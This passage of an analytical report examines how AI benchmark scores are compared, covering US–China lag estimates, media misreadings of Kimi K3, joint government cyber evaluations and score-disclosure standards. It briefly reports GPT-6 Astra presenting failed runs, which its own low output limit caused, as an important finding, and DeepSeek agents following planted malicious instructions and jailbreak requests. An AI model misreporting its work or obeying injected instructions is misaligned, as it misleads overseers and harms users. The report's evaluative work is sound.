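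These are good precautions that few launch tables match. But an evaluator who chooses tests in advance can still choose ones on which American models are likely to do well. The GPQA check is also weak evidence about the agent tests, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions well and still be poorly suited to a particular harness. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent software and budgets. And V4's 32% on the hacking challenges is partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only a subset and used IRT to fill in the rest.

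The best support for CAISI's finding that V4 was comparable to GPT-5 comes from a tester outside the government, Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which V4 scored 149.2, GPT-5 150, Opus 4.6 155.0 and GPT-5.4 156.5. The 90% interval for V4 ends at 151.2, well below the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These results don't settle whether the American lead was growing, a separate claim that depends on many more models than V4.

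CAISI's cost comparison is weaker than its capability estimate because it includes only one US model. CAISI left out US models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Comparing models of similar ability is sensible, and GPT-5.4 mini's estimated ability of 749 is close to V4's 800. But the filter removes the expensive models that a customer might replace, so the result can't show how much that customer would save. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money spent on failures.

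### Five lags from one score

Lag estimates can differ even when everyone agrees on the scores. Models come out every few weeks or months, so there is rarely an older model with exactly the same score as the new one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, lists three ways around this. Measuring from the nearest frontier model that scores below the new one overstates the lag, while measuring from the nearest one above understates it. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines and compare those.

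Epoch AI has also compared the United States and China by looking for the last day on which the leading US model was no better than the best Chinese one, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. For open and closed models, it has looked for the last day on which the leader's advantage was not statistically significant.

Applied to V4's score of 149.2 on its release date, 24 April 2026, the five rules give very different answers.

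| Measure the lag from | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| The release of the last record-setting model that V4 beats (o3-pro) | June 2025 | 10.4 months |
| The day on which the frontier's trend line reaches V4's score | July 2025 | 9.2 months |
| The release of the first record-setting model that beats V4 (GPT-5) | August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| The day the leader moved more than one point above V4 (GPT-5 Pro) | October 2025 | 6.5 months |
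| The day the leader became significantly better than V4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | November 2025 | 5.2 months |

The last row relies on Epoch AI's published intervals and could change with a more exact test. The fourth row is also fragile. GPT-5 Pro scores 1.05 points above V4, and if its score were 0.1 points lower, the lag would shrink to just over five months.

None of these rules is wrong. The last one is based on when V4 could still pass for a frontier model, so the more uncertain V4's score is, the sooner it appears to have caught up. The third rule doesn't give V4 this advantage. Epoch AI reports that the choice between these two rules would change its average lag for open models in early 2026 from four months to six.

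### Why published lags disagree

| Estimate | Who is behind whom | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind US models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind US models | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind US models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
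| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed ones in cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates don't all compare the same groups. Epoch AI's two general comparisons overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but they aren't interchangeable. Alibaba, for example, has offered some of its best Qwen models only as a service, without releasing their weights.

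China's estimated lag also depends on which Chinese model is used. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so one it hadn't evaluated could be better. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0, slightly above V4, although their intervals overlap. Measured against the trend line in late April, China's lag was just under eight months using Kimi K2.6 and more than nine using V4. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reduced the lag to about five months in July.

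Every lag depends partly on release dates. It grows by one day each day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly. Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months dates from May 2024, just as the first Chinese model overtook the original GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Commentators writing the week before and the week after that launch could both have correctly reported very different lags.

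Unreleased models usually make the true gap larger than the published one. Epoch AI notes that leading closed labs don't always release their most capable systems. Measuring a lag from the announcement of OpenAI's o3 instead of its release would add four months, but this would overstate the lag because the released o3 was not the same model as the preview. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, and outsiders can't tell how these would change the comparison.

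Epoch AI gives a second reason why its figure for open models may be too low. These models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. CAISI's tests of V4 fit this pattern.

Lags differ by subject too. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag in cybersecurity, six to seven months, is longer than the general lag of four months, though the two figures cover different parts of 2026. The order of the American labs also changes with the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so a claim that either lab was ahead was true only if it named the subject.

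A lag in months depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. A follower 8 points behind would have been 16 months behind at the old pace and is about 7 months behind at the new one. So the lag can shrink even if the difference in ability doesn't. A follower 7 months behind also won't necessarily catch up in 7 months, because the leader will have improved in the meantime.

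Epoch AI estimates all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change an old model's score. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 144.6 in the data behind the US–China comparison to 146.5 in the May 2026 data. GPT-5 stayed at 150 because Epoch AI fixes its score to define the scale. The gap between the two models shrank by almost 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress at the current pace, although neither model had changed.

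### Checking an index against real work

A general index might still be the best single guide to which model does more useful work. Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Graders check each result against a list of what Epoch AI expects from a human employee, and the model's score is the share of the list it meets.

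*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65% in the October round of 11 tasks. The two models were also close on the capabilities index.

This is weak evidence that the index predicts useful work, because a test this small can't distinguish between models that are close. Suppose one model's lead over another varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of its average lead over 11 tasks would be 25 ÷ √11, or about 7.5 points, so the lead would have to be about 15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Two models that tie on such a test could still differ noticeably in how useful they are.

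A high rank on the index also doesn't mean that a model's work is good enough to use. In November, Hong found that the two top-ranked models fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The percentages from this test are also hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because it may have satisfied the easy items and missed the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned a pilot experiment and set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A supervisor would have to reject the experiment no matter how many other items on the list it satisfied.

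Epoch AI's tasks also cover only one kind of work. For the GDPx benchmark, on which GPT-6.2 Astra came first, Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the most advanced models to be worth their price, such as chip design, finance and law. They left out others, such as government and real estate. An employer in one of those fields would learn more from testing models on a few dozen of its own tasks than from either ranking.

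## How officials and the press have used these comparisons

In the weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American commentators and politicians put China's lag in AI at a few weeks, three to six months, or six to eight months. They disagreed partly because they relied on different tests. Several also drew conclusions that their test couldn't support.

### What the first results showed

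Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It was nearly even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it beat on 19.

Moonshot had also chosen the tests. Twelve covered vision, 12 covered agent tasks, eight covered coding and three mostly covered knowledge. None covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test among them. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, K3 did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3 did much better at writing fast code for AI chips, where scaling01 put it level with Fable 5.

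K3 also ranked high on independent leaderboards. The newsletter Interconnects reported that it was second on Vals AI's index, third on Artificial Analysis' index and first on the Arena's front-end coding leaderboard. The front-end ranking is the narrowest of the three and was quoted the most. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives K3's preliminary rating as 1,679 and reports that it came first in six of seven categories.

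The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* carefully summarized the early evidence. It described K3 as level with Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and said the size of the remaining gap was unclear.

### "China just erased America's AI lead"

On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that the model, K3, had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in real work. A day later, Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead".

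The main evidence was two Arena rankings. K3 ranked first in front-end coding, and in the broader text ranking it was ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios wrote that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". A model that matches where the leader was weeks ago is still behind, so the article supports a smaller claim than its headline.

Axios also compared these rankings with CAISI's spring estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, and suggested that this gap might have shrunk sharply. But CAISI had used nine benchmarks with right and wrong answers, while the Arena counts votes. To show that the gap had shrunk, someone would have to measure both Chinese models the same way.

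By the trend-line method on Epoch AI's index, China's lag was just under eight months in late April, using Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6. After K3's release, scaling01 put the lag at about six months, so it had shrunk, but most of it remained. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, about ten points above scaling01's preliminary estimate for K3.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* made a similar mistake with a different estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios pointed out that ten weeks later K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, and took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. None of Moonshot's 35 tests covered cybersecurity, so they couldn't show whether Amodei's estimate was still right.

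Other publications also put a stronger claim in the headline than in the text. Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reported Moonshot's admission that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *China blows past America on AI* (2026) opened by saying that China was "closing the gap quickly", which implies that it was still behind.

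Claims about price also need care, because the saving depends on which rival a model is compared with. Axios reported that K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 and argued that a model near the frontier at that discount might be the more attractive choice. On Artificial Analysis' index, with every model at maximum reasoning effort, K3 cost $0.95 per task, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and Fable 5 $2.75. K3 was 65% cheaper than Fable 5 but only 9% cheaper than Sol, which also ranked above it.

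### David Sacks and the case against regulation

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded to K3 on 17 July in a post on X, quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He called it concerning that a Chinese model had taken first place on the Frontend Code Arena for the first time and was "scoring at or near the frontier" elsewhere. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, which he called "how you lose the AI race".

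Sacks described the ranking correctly, and "at or near the frontier" was a fair summary of K3's other results. He still needed evidence that regulation had slowed American developers or soon would. The push for federal approval was recent, and Anthropic's proposal to let the government block unsafe models was five weeks old. These rules did not yet exist, so they are unlikely to explain how Moonshot caught up.

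Sacks could reply that he was warning about the future, but then the size of the lead matters a great deal. If federal approval delayed every American release by two months, American models that were five months ahead would keep a three-month lead, while models that were three weeks ahead would fall behind. An official can't learn from a ranking of web pages which of these cases is closer to the truth.

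Sacks's broader worry has some support. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models partly because of legal uncertainty about releasing them. If so, policy was already affecting which models the public could compare. But the American lead would also have been larger than the published scores suggested, and the race less close than Sacks implied.

### A gap of weeks

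On 18 July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". His central claim was that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag was out of date and that the gap had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

One of the independent indexes, Artificial Analysis, ranked K3 above Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 49 days earlier, and below Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. Counting back to those two releases gives a lag of five to seven weeks for K3.

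Epoch AI's index gives a much longer lag. Using the results available in July, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Based on the release dates of those two models, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The 90% interval for its score ran from 153.9 to 158.2, so the lag was uncertain too.

The two indexes differ partly because they include different tests. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch AI's for general ability because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's index seems the right choice for a claim about "frontier AI", but a company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably care more about the shorter lag on Artificial Analysis' index.

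Both calculations measure how long ago American companies had a model as good as K3, but officials often need to know how long China will take to match the best American model. Anthropic had launched a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April as part of its Project Glasswing programme. When K3 came out 100 days later, there was still no Chinese equivalent.

scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and estimated that they would reach Mythos Preview's level around March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The 90% range was about nine to 14 months. This is a forecast from a fitted line, and Anthropic has not published a score for Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's own scale, so scaling01 had to convert one. But "weeks" cannot be the answer to the forward-looking question, because China was already more than three months behind by that measure.

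Fedasiuk's claim also changed as the newspaper shortened it. Shen opens the article by saying that K3 had narrowed the gap to "a matter of weeks", omitting Fedasiuk's qualifier "something approaching". Below the headline, the newspaper attributes to "analysts" the view that K3 "could narrow the gap" within weeks. Fedasiuk had estimated how far behind China was, but a reader would take that line as a prediction of how soon China would catch up.

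### The government cyber tests

The American and British governments' testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, published a joint evaluation a week after Kimi K3's launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking ability. The agencies ran a small selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on one benchmark with 41 tasks. Their estimates for other models used more tasks and covered more kinds of cyber work.

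*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on that benchmark, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. With 41 tasks, the standard error of K3's score is at most about 7 points, so the 44-point gap is too large to be due to chance. K3 also scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, but that lead could be due to chance on such a short test.

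The models ranked in the same order on a second test. The agencies asked each model to carry out a simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, the best American models reached step 28.5 of 32, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

The agencies switched off the American closed models' safeguards, which normally block dangerous requests. This was reasonable for measuring what the models can do, but the public doesn't get them in that form. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Someone with ordinary access might get more help with hacking from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses, although the evaluation did not test this.

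Officials should not take "well behind" to mean safe. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and the agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it network access. Real attacks would often be harder, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Britain's AISI also warned that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do, because it had not looked for settings that might improve their performance. The same problem may have affected K3, but a slight underestimate would explain only a small part of a 44-point gap. AISI added that readers could not draw inferences about capabilities other than cyber.

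The institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It did this work before it could test K3. On 9 August, nearly two weeks after Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the same range for "the most capable" open models. The article's first sentence said the finding concerned cyber capabilities, but its headline did not. Shen's headline about the K3 tests included the word "cyberattack", which shows that a headline has room for this qualification.

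Some experts also went further than the evaluation did. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with Council on Foreign Relations president Froman (2026), the council's Chris McGuire said the joint assessment had concluded that K3 was probably closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The assessment, as updated on 12 August, gives no lag in months, though McGuire may have estimated one from its chart of models' cyber scores by release date.

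McGuire then said that K3 showed China staying "around 6–8 months behind the United States" in AI. The estimate may be reasonable, but the hacking tests don't establish it. Lags differ by subject, so McGuire would have needed results from other subjects to support a general figure.

### Ro Khanna's three to six months

On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna objected that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

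Khanna twice put China's lag at three to six months. He first wrote that Chinese models were "potentially" that far behind, and later attributed the estimate to "some experts", whom he did not name. Neither sentence has its own footnote. The nearest footnote comes after the following sentence and cites a CNN article.

The range was nevertheless a fair summary of what several close observers thought.

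| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | China and the United States in frontier AI | Approaching "a matter of weeks" |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis' index | K3 and American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Interconnects | Open and closed models, or Chinese and American ones | 3 to 5 months |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | K3 and American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
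| McGuire | China and the United States in AI | 6 to 8 months |

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. The blogger also warned that K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, and that all its published scores used maximum effort, usually with many more tokens than Fable or Sol would use on similar tests. These estimates are partly judgement, and the people who made them had seen many of the same scores, so they don't independently confirm Khanna's range.

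In his letter, Khanna accurately quoted the joint cyber evaluation on K3's weak safeguards but left out its main finding, that K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking. A reader would learn that K3 attempts attacks and that China may be only three months behind, and could easily assume that K3 was nearly as good at hacking as the American models.

The omission doesn't undermine Khanna's main request. Many people use Chinese models, so CAISI would have reason to study propaganda in them whether they were three months behind or 12. A general capability score is also little help in judging propaganda, because a model can be weak at mathematics and still write persuasive articles.

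### Howard Lutnick and the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation

A year earlier, the Trump administration had made a claim in the opposite direction. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models, one flagship each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and two smaller OpenAI models on 19 benchmarks. In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

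CAISI found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks". CAISI doesn't explain in the announcement whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth more. If DeepSeek solved 40 of 100 tasks, the American model would have solved more than 60 under the first reading and more than 48 under the second. The American model has a clear lead under both readings, but only the first comes close to supporting the phrase "far behind".

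"American AI" was also broader than the tests supported. CAISI compared two American companies with one Chinese company, leaving out Alibaba, Moonshot and the rest of the Chinese industry. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the evaluation did not include DeepSeek's new V3.2 either. Evaluators often can't avoid leaving out a model that has just appeared, but the omission limits what an official can say about who is ahead on the day of the announcement.

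Lutnick's warning about security had stronger evidence. CAISI reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These results are good reasons for a company to be careful with DeepSeek, but they don't establish Lutnick's conclusion that all foreign AI is dangerous.

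Lutnick used the word "dominates", and less than ten months later Axios used "erased". The change on Epoch AI's index was far smaller, from an average lag of seven months to a lag of about five months for K3. Much of the apparent swing came from the choice of words and tests.

### Misreading and advocacy

Some of these statements look like misreadings and others like advocacy. Axios had no obvious reason to conflate Amodei's cyber estimate with general benchmark scores, so it probably did so by mistake. Sacks named the exact leaderboard, which suggests he knew what it measured and used it to support a view he already held. Axios noted that he had championed the same approach for years.

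The same model also served several other arguments:

- The Washington Examiner piece used K3 to oppose limits on open models.
- McGuire used it to argue for cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power and keeping their models out of American businesses.
- The Decoder wrote that it raised fresh doubts about whether export controls were working.
- Interconnects called for a rapid effort to build the government's ability to evaluate models.

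Some of these proposals are compatible, but K3's scores can't show which to adopt. Each depends on other evidence, such as how much a rule would slow American companies or how much computing power Moonshot got from abroad. If the speaker would recommend the same thing with a lag twice as long, the score is only an illustration, and a reader can judge the proposal without settling who is ahead.

McGuire, who favours strict controls on China, gave one of the longest lags in the table, and Fedasiuk gave the shortest. Either could have been right, since advocacy doesn't make an estimate wrong. Interconnects observed that companies have incentives to exaggerate what their own models can do, and their competitors to exaggerate the risks. The practical response is to check the tests behind a claim, whoever makes it.

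The statements show how officials and journalists used the scores, and the newspaper analyses that Baack and colleagues cite examined coverage. Neither is direct evidence of what readers believed or how people without technical training understand a launch table. To find out, a researcher could show officials the same table with and without its footnotes, then ask which company is ahead, by how much and how sure they are. A second version of the study could replace the table with a headline. If the footnotes barely changed the answers, better footnotes would do little to prevent the mistakes described here.

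### Three claims rewritten

Axios wrote, "China just erased America's AI lead." The July evidence supports this version instead: "A Chinese model has beaten the best American ones in votes on front-end coding, but it ranks third on a broader index, behind models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in the past six weeks." Readers still get the surprising news, and they also learn that the two leading models are still American.

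Fedasiuk says the gap has closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks." A supported version would say that Kimi K3 is five to seven weeks behind American models on Artificial Analysis' index, but four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index, according to preliminary results. Someone could still argue for the first index, but readers should know that the choice changes the estimate by about three months.

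Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's results support the narrower claim that the best OpenAI or Anthropic model it tested beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI did not test DeepSeek's newest model or other Chinese companies' models. Lutnick could have made the security argument separately, using the results on hijacked agents and malicious requests.

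## What a report must disclose for scores to be compared

A careful reader could have caught many of the mistakes in the Kimi K3 debate, but only by searching footnotes, model cards and leaderboards for the test conditions behind each score. Sometimes nobody has published those conditions, which is why Epoch AI could not explain the ten-point gap between its score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's. A reporting standard would require whoever publishes a score to state the conditions beside it.

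### Nine facts for every score

The checks in the earlier sections depend on nine facts. The right-hand column gives them for an invented example in which model A scored 71.5% on a test of 400 software bugs.

| Fact | Why a reader needs it | Entry for model A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and access route | The name "o3" covered two different models, and hosts can run the same model badly | Version of 14 October 2026, through the developer's own service, safeguards on, no fallback model |
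| Benchmark version and number of tasks | A new version can change every score, and missing tasks can hide a small deficit | Version 2.1; 388 of 400 tasks, because 12 don't run on the tester's computers |
| Prompt and rule for reading answers | A grader may mark right answers wrong if it can't read one model's format | Published prompt; hidden tests check the finished code |
| Attempts and how they combine | A vote among 64 attempts added 16 points to one of Grok 3's scores | Average of five single attempts per task |
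| Tools and harness | Switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on one test by up to 11 points | Command line and file editor, no internet; version 1.4 of a public harness |
| Effort, token and time limits | GPT-6 Astra scored from 43 to 57 on one index, depending on effort | "High" effort; 2 million tokens and three hours per task |
| Treatment of errors and refusals | Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from 2nd to 94th on one test | Up to three retries after a failed connection; refusals and timeouts count as failures |
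| Interval | It helps show whether a gap is larger than chance | 68.0% to 75.0% (95% interval) |
| Source and date of each rival's score | A copied score may be old or come from a different set-up | Model B: 69.0%, from its developer's launch post of 3 September 2026; all 400 tasks, one run, maximum effort, developer's own harness |

With these entries, a reader can judge A's 2.5-point lead. The 12 missing tasks can't reverse it, because A would still score 69.4% if it failed them all. But chance could reverse it, since A's interval alone extends 3.5 points each way. The harnesses also differ, and the table doesn't show which model that helped. This test therefore doesn't show which model is better.

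When a tester has tuned the settings to suit a model, a tenth useful fact would be which questions were used for the tuning. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns against choosing settings on the same questions that produce the final score. The network, which consists of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score as a starting point. On a short test, this split makes the score much less precise. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, so the standard error of a 90% score would double from 2.1 to 4.2 points. Testers could avoid this by tuning on a similar benchmark instead.

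Readers also can't tell from details about individual scores which tests a developer left out. To show this, the developer would have to list every benchmark it ran, ideally before seeing the results.

### When one model has two scores

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that collects published scores and shows which facts are missing. In June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public repository. The format has fields for the prompt, temperature, output limit and the tester's relationship to the developer. Converters exist for several common testing programs, so a developer that uses one of those programs could publish in this format with little extra work.

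The site also specifies what vague benchmark names refer to. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" to an accuracy score that Artificial Analysis reported for MATH-500, a subset of that benchmark.

When the same model has more than one score on the same benchmark and measure, the site calculates how far apart they are:

spread = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ (top of the scale − bottom of the scale)

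The site flags any spread above 0.05, or 5% of the scale, in a single model's scores, whether they come from one tester using different settings or from different testers. It does not apply this rule to gaps between rival models, so a flag means that a model's own score is in doubt and does not indicate the size of its lead.

For example, the highest score reported for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 was Anthropic's 75.4%, and the lowest was Meta's 68.3%. The rule would flag this 7.1-point difference, which is a spread of 0.071 on a 100-point scale.

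The rule can miss smaller differences that change a ranking. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores for Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional have a spread of 0.04, which would not trigger a flag, even though GPT-5.6 Sol's score lies between them. But on AIME, two problems out of 30 are worth 6.7 points, so chance can trigger a flag. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold ignores chance variation and may need to differ between measures.

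The rule also covers very little of the public record, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have scores from only one party. The site flags 7.2% of the remaining pairs for disagreement between parties. It flags 94 of 181 (52%) when it counts only groups of results where several organisations' scores on the same measure could be compared. Most scores therefore have no flag because there is no second score, rather than because testers agree.

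Some of the flagged gaps are large. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one organisation reports 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two MMLU-Pro scores may be for different models.

Missing settings are far more common than flagged disagreements. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the output limit. No results on agent benchmarks included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent's work. In 180 pairings scored by both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 17% of them on average.

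These figures cover only what the database includes, and some developers may have published settings that are missing from it. The gaps in the agent results are the most serious because those scores depend most on the settings.

### What three safety reports left out

STREAM is a narrower checklist for reporting how a model did on benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. It has 28 criteria, or 23 after merging alternatives such as those for human and automated grading. The criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat, how the test was built, the model's settings and results, a comparison point such as human experts, and the conclusions.

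*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers independently assessed most of the evaluations, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. The three had helped write STREAM, so they were testing the reports against their own standard.

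Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, but each report on its own met fewer. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. No report met the other seven criteria, which include a full account of the prompts, tools and other methods that testers used to get the model's best performance.

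All three companies used versions of the same virology test but reported different facts about it. Google gave confidence intervals and left out the human experts' scores, while the other two did the reverse, so readers had neither figure for all three.

A change of answer format hid an improvement on the virology test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder format, in which a model must identify every correct answer. When they tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format may have been too easy to separate the models. OpenAI stated the format it used, but readers also needed to know that it differed from the recommended one, which the test's makers published only after OpenAI's report.

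Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, all published before STREAM. The results therefore probably overstate how well the whole industry was reporting at the time, and they don't show whether companies have improved since.

### Official guidance

The most relevant American document is the draft AI 800-2, which covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary. NIST's news list shows no final version as of late November, but it doesn't show the January draft either, so its status is uncertain.

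The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on research into the reliability of AI agents, which an average score can hide.

The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, builds on AI 800-2. It is mainly for outside testers, not for developers writing launch posts, and it leaves most of the detail on agent tests to other guides, although those tests now fill many launch tables.

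The table compares the three most detailed proposals with the nine facts. For Evaluation Cards, it covers only the facts behind the site's warnings about individual scores.

| Fact | Evaluation Cards | STREAM | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and access | Matches different names for the same model | Exact version and active safeguards | Version, host and safeguards |
| Benchmark version and tasks | Identifies the subset and measure | Number of tasks and changes from the standard method | Version label |
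| Prompt and answer rule | Has a place for the prompt but doesn't require it | Scoring method; prompt as part of the testing methods | Prompt template and scoring settings |
| Attempts | Measure, such as pass@1 | Number of runs and type of average | Number of attempts and how they combine |
| Tools and harness | Harness, for agent tests | Part of the testing methods | Mostly outside its scope |
| Effort and limits | Output limit, plus an agent's other limits | Part of the testing methods | Reasoning effort and other settings |
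| Errors and refusals | No | Safeguards only | Faults found and how testers fixed them |
| Interval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source of rivals' scores | Who reported each score | No | No |

None of the three covers disclosure of the source, date and settings of each rival's score in a developer's launch table. The omission is understandable, because STREAM and the International Network's guide are mainly about testing a model properly. But a standard for comparisons between companies would have to include these details.

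Another NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), requires much less. Its basic template for models requires only the field that identifies the model. Evaluation results are optional, although an annex offers a more detailed version of the template. The draft also excludes added components such as safety classifiers. A developer following it would not have to disclose that Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions put to Fable 5.

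### What the law requires

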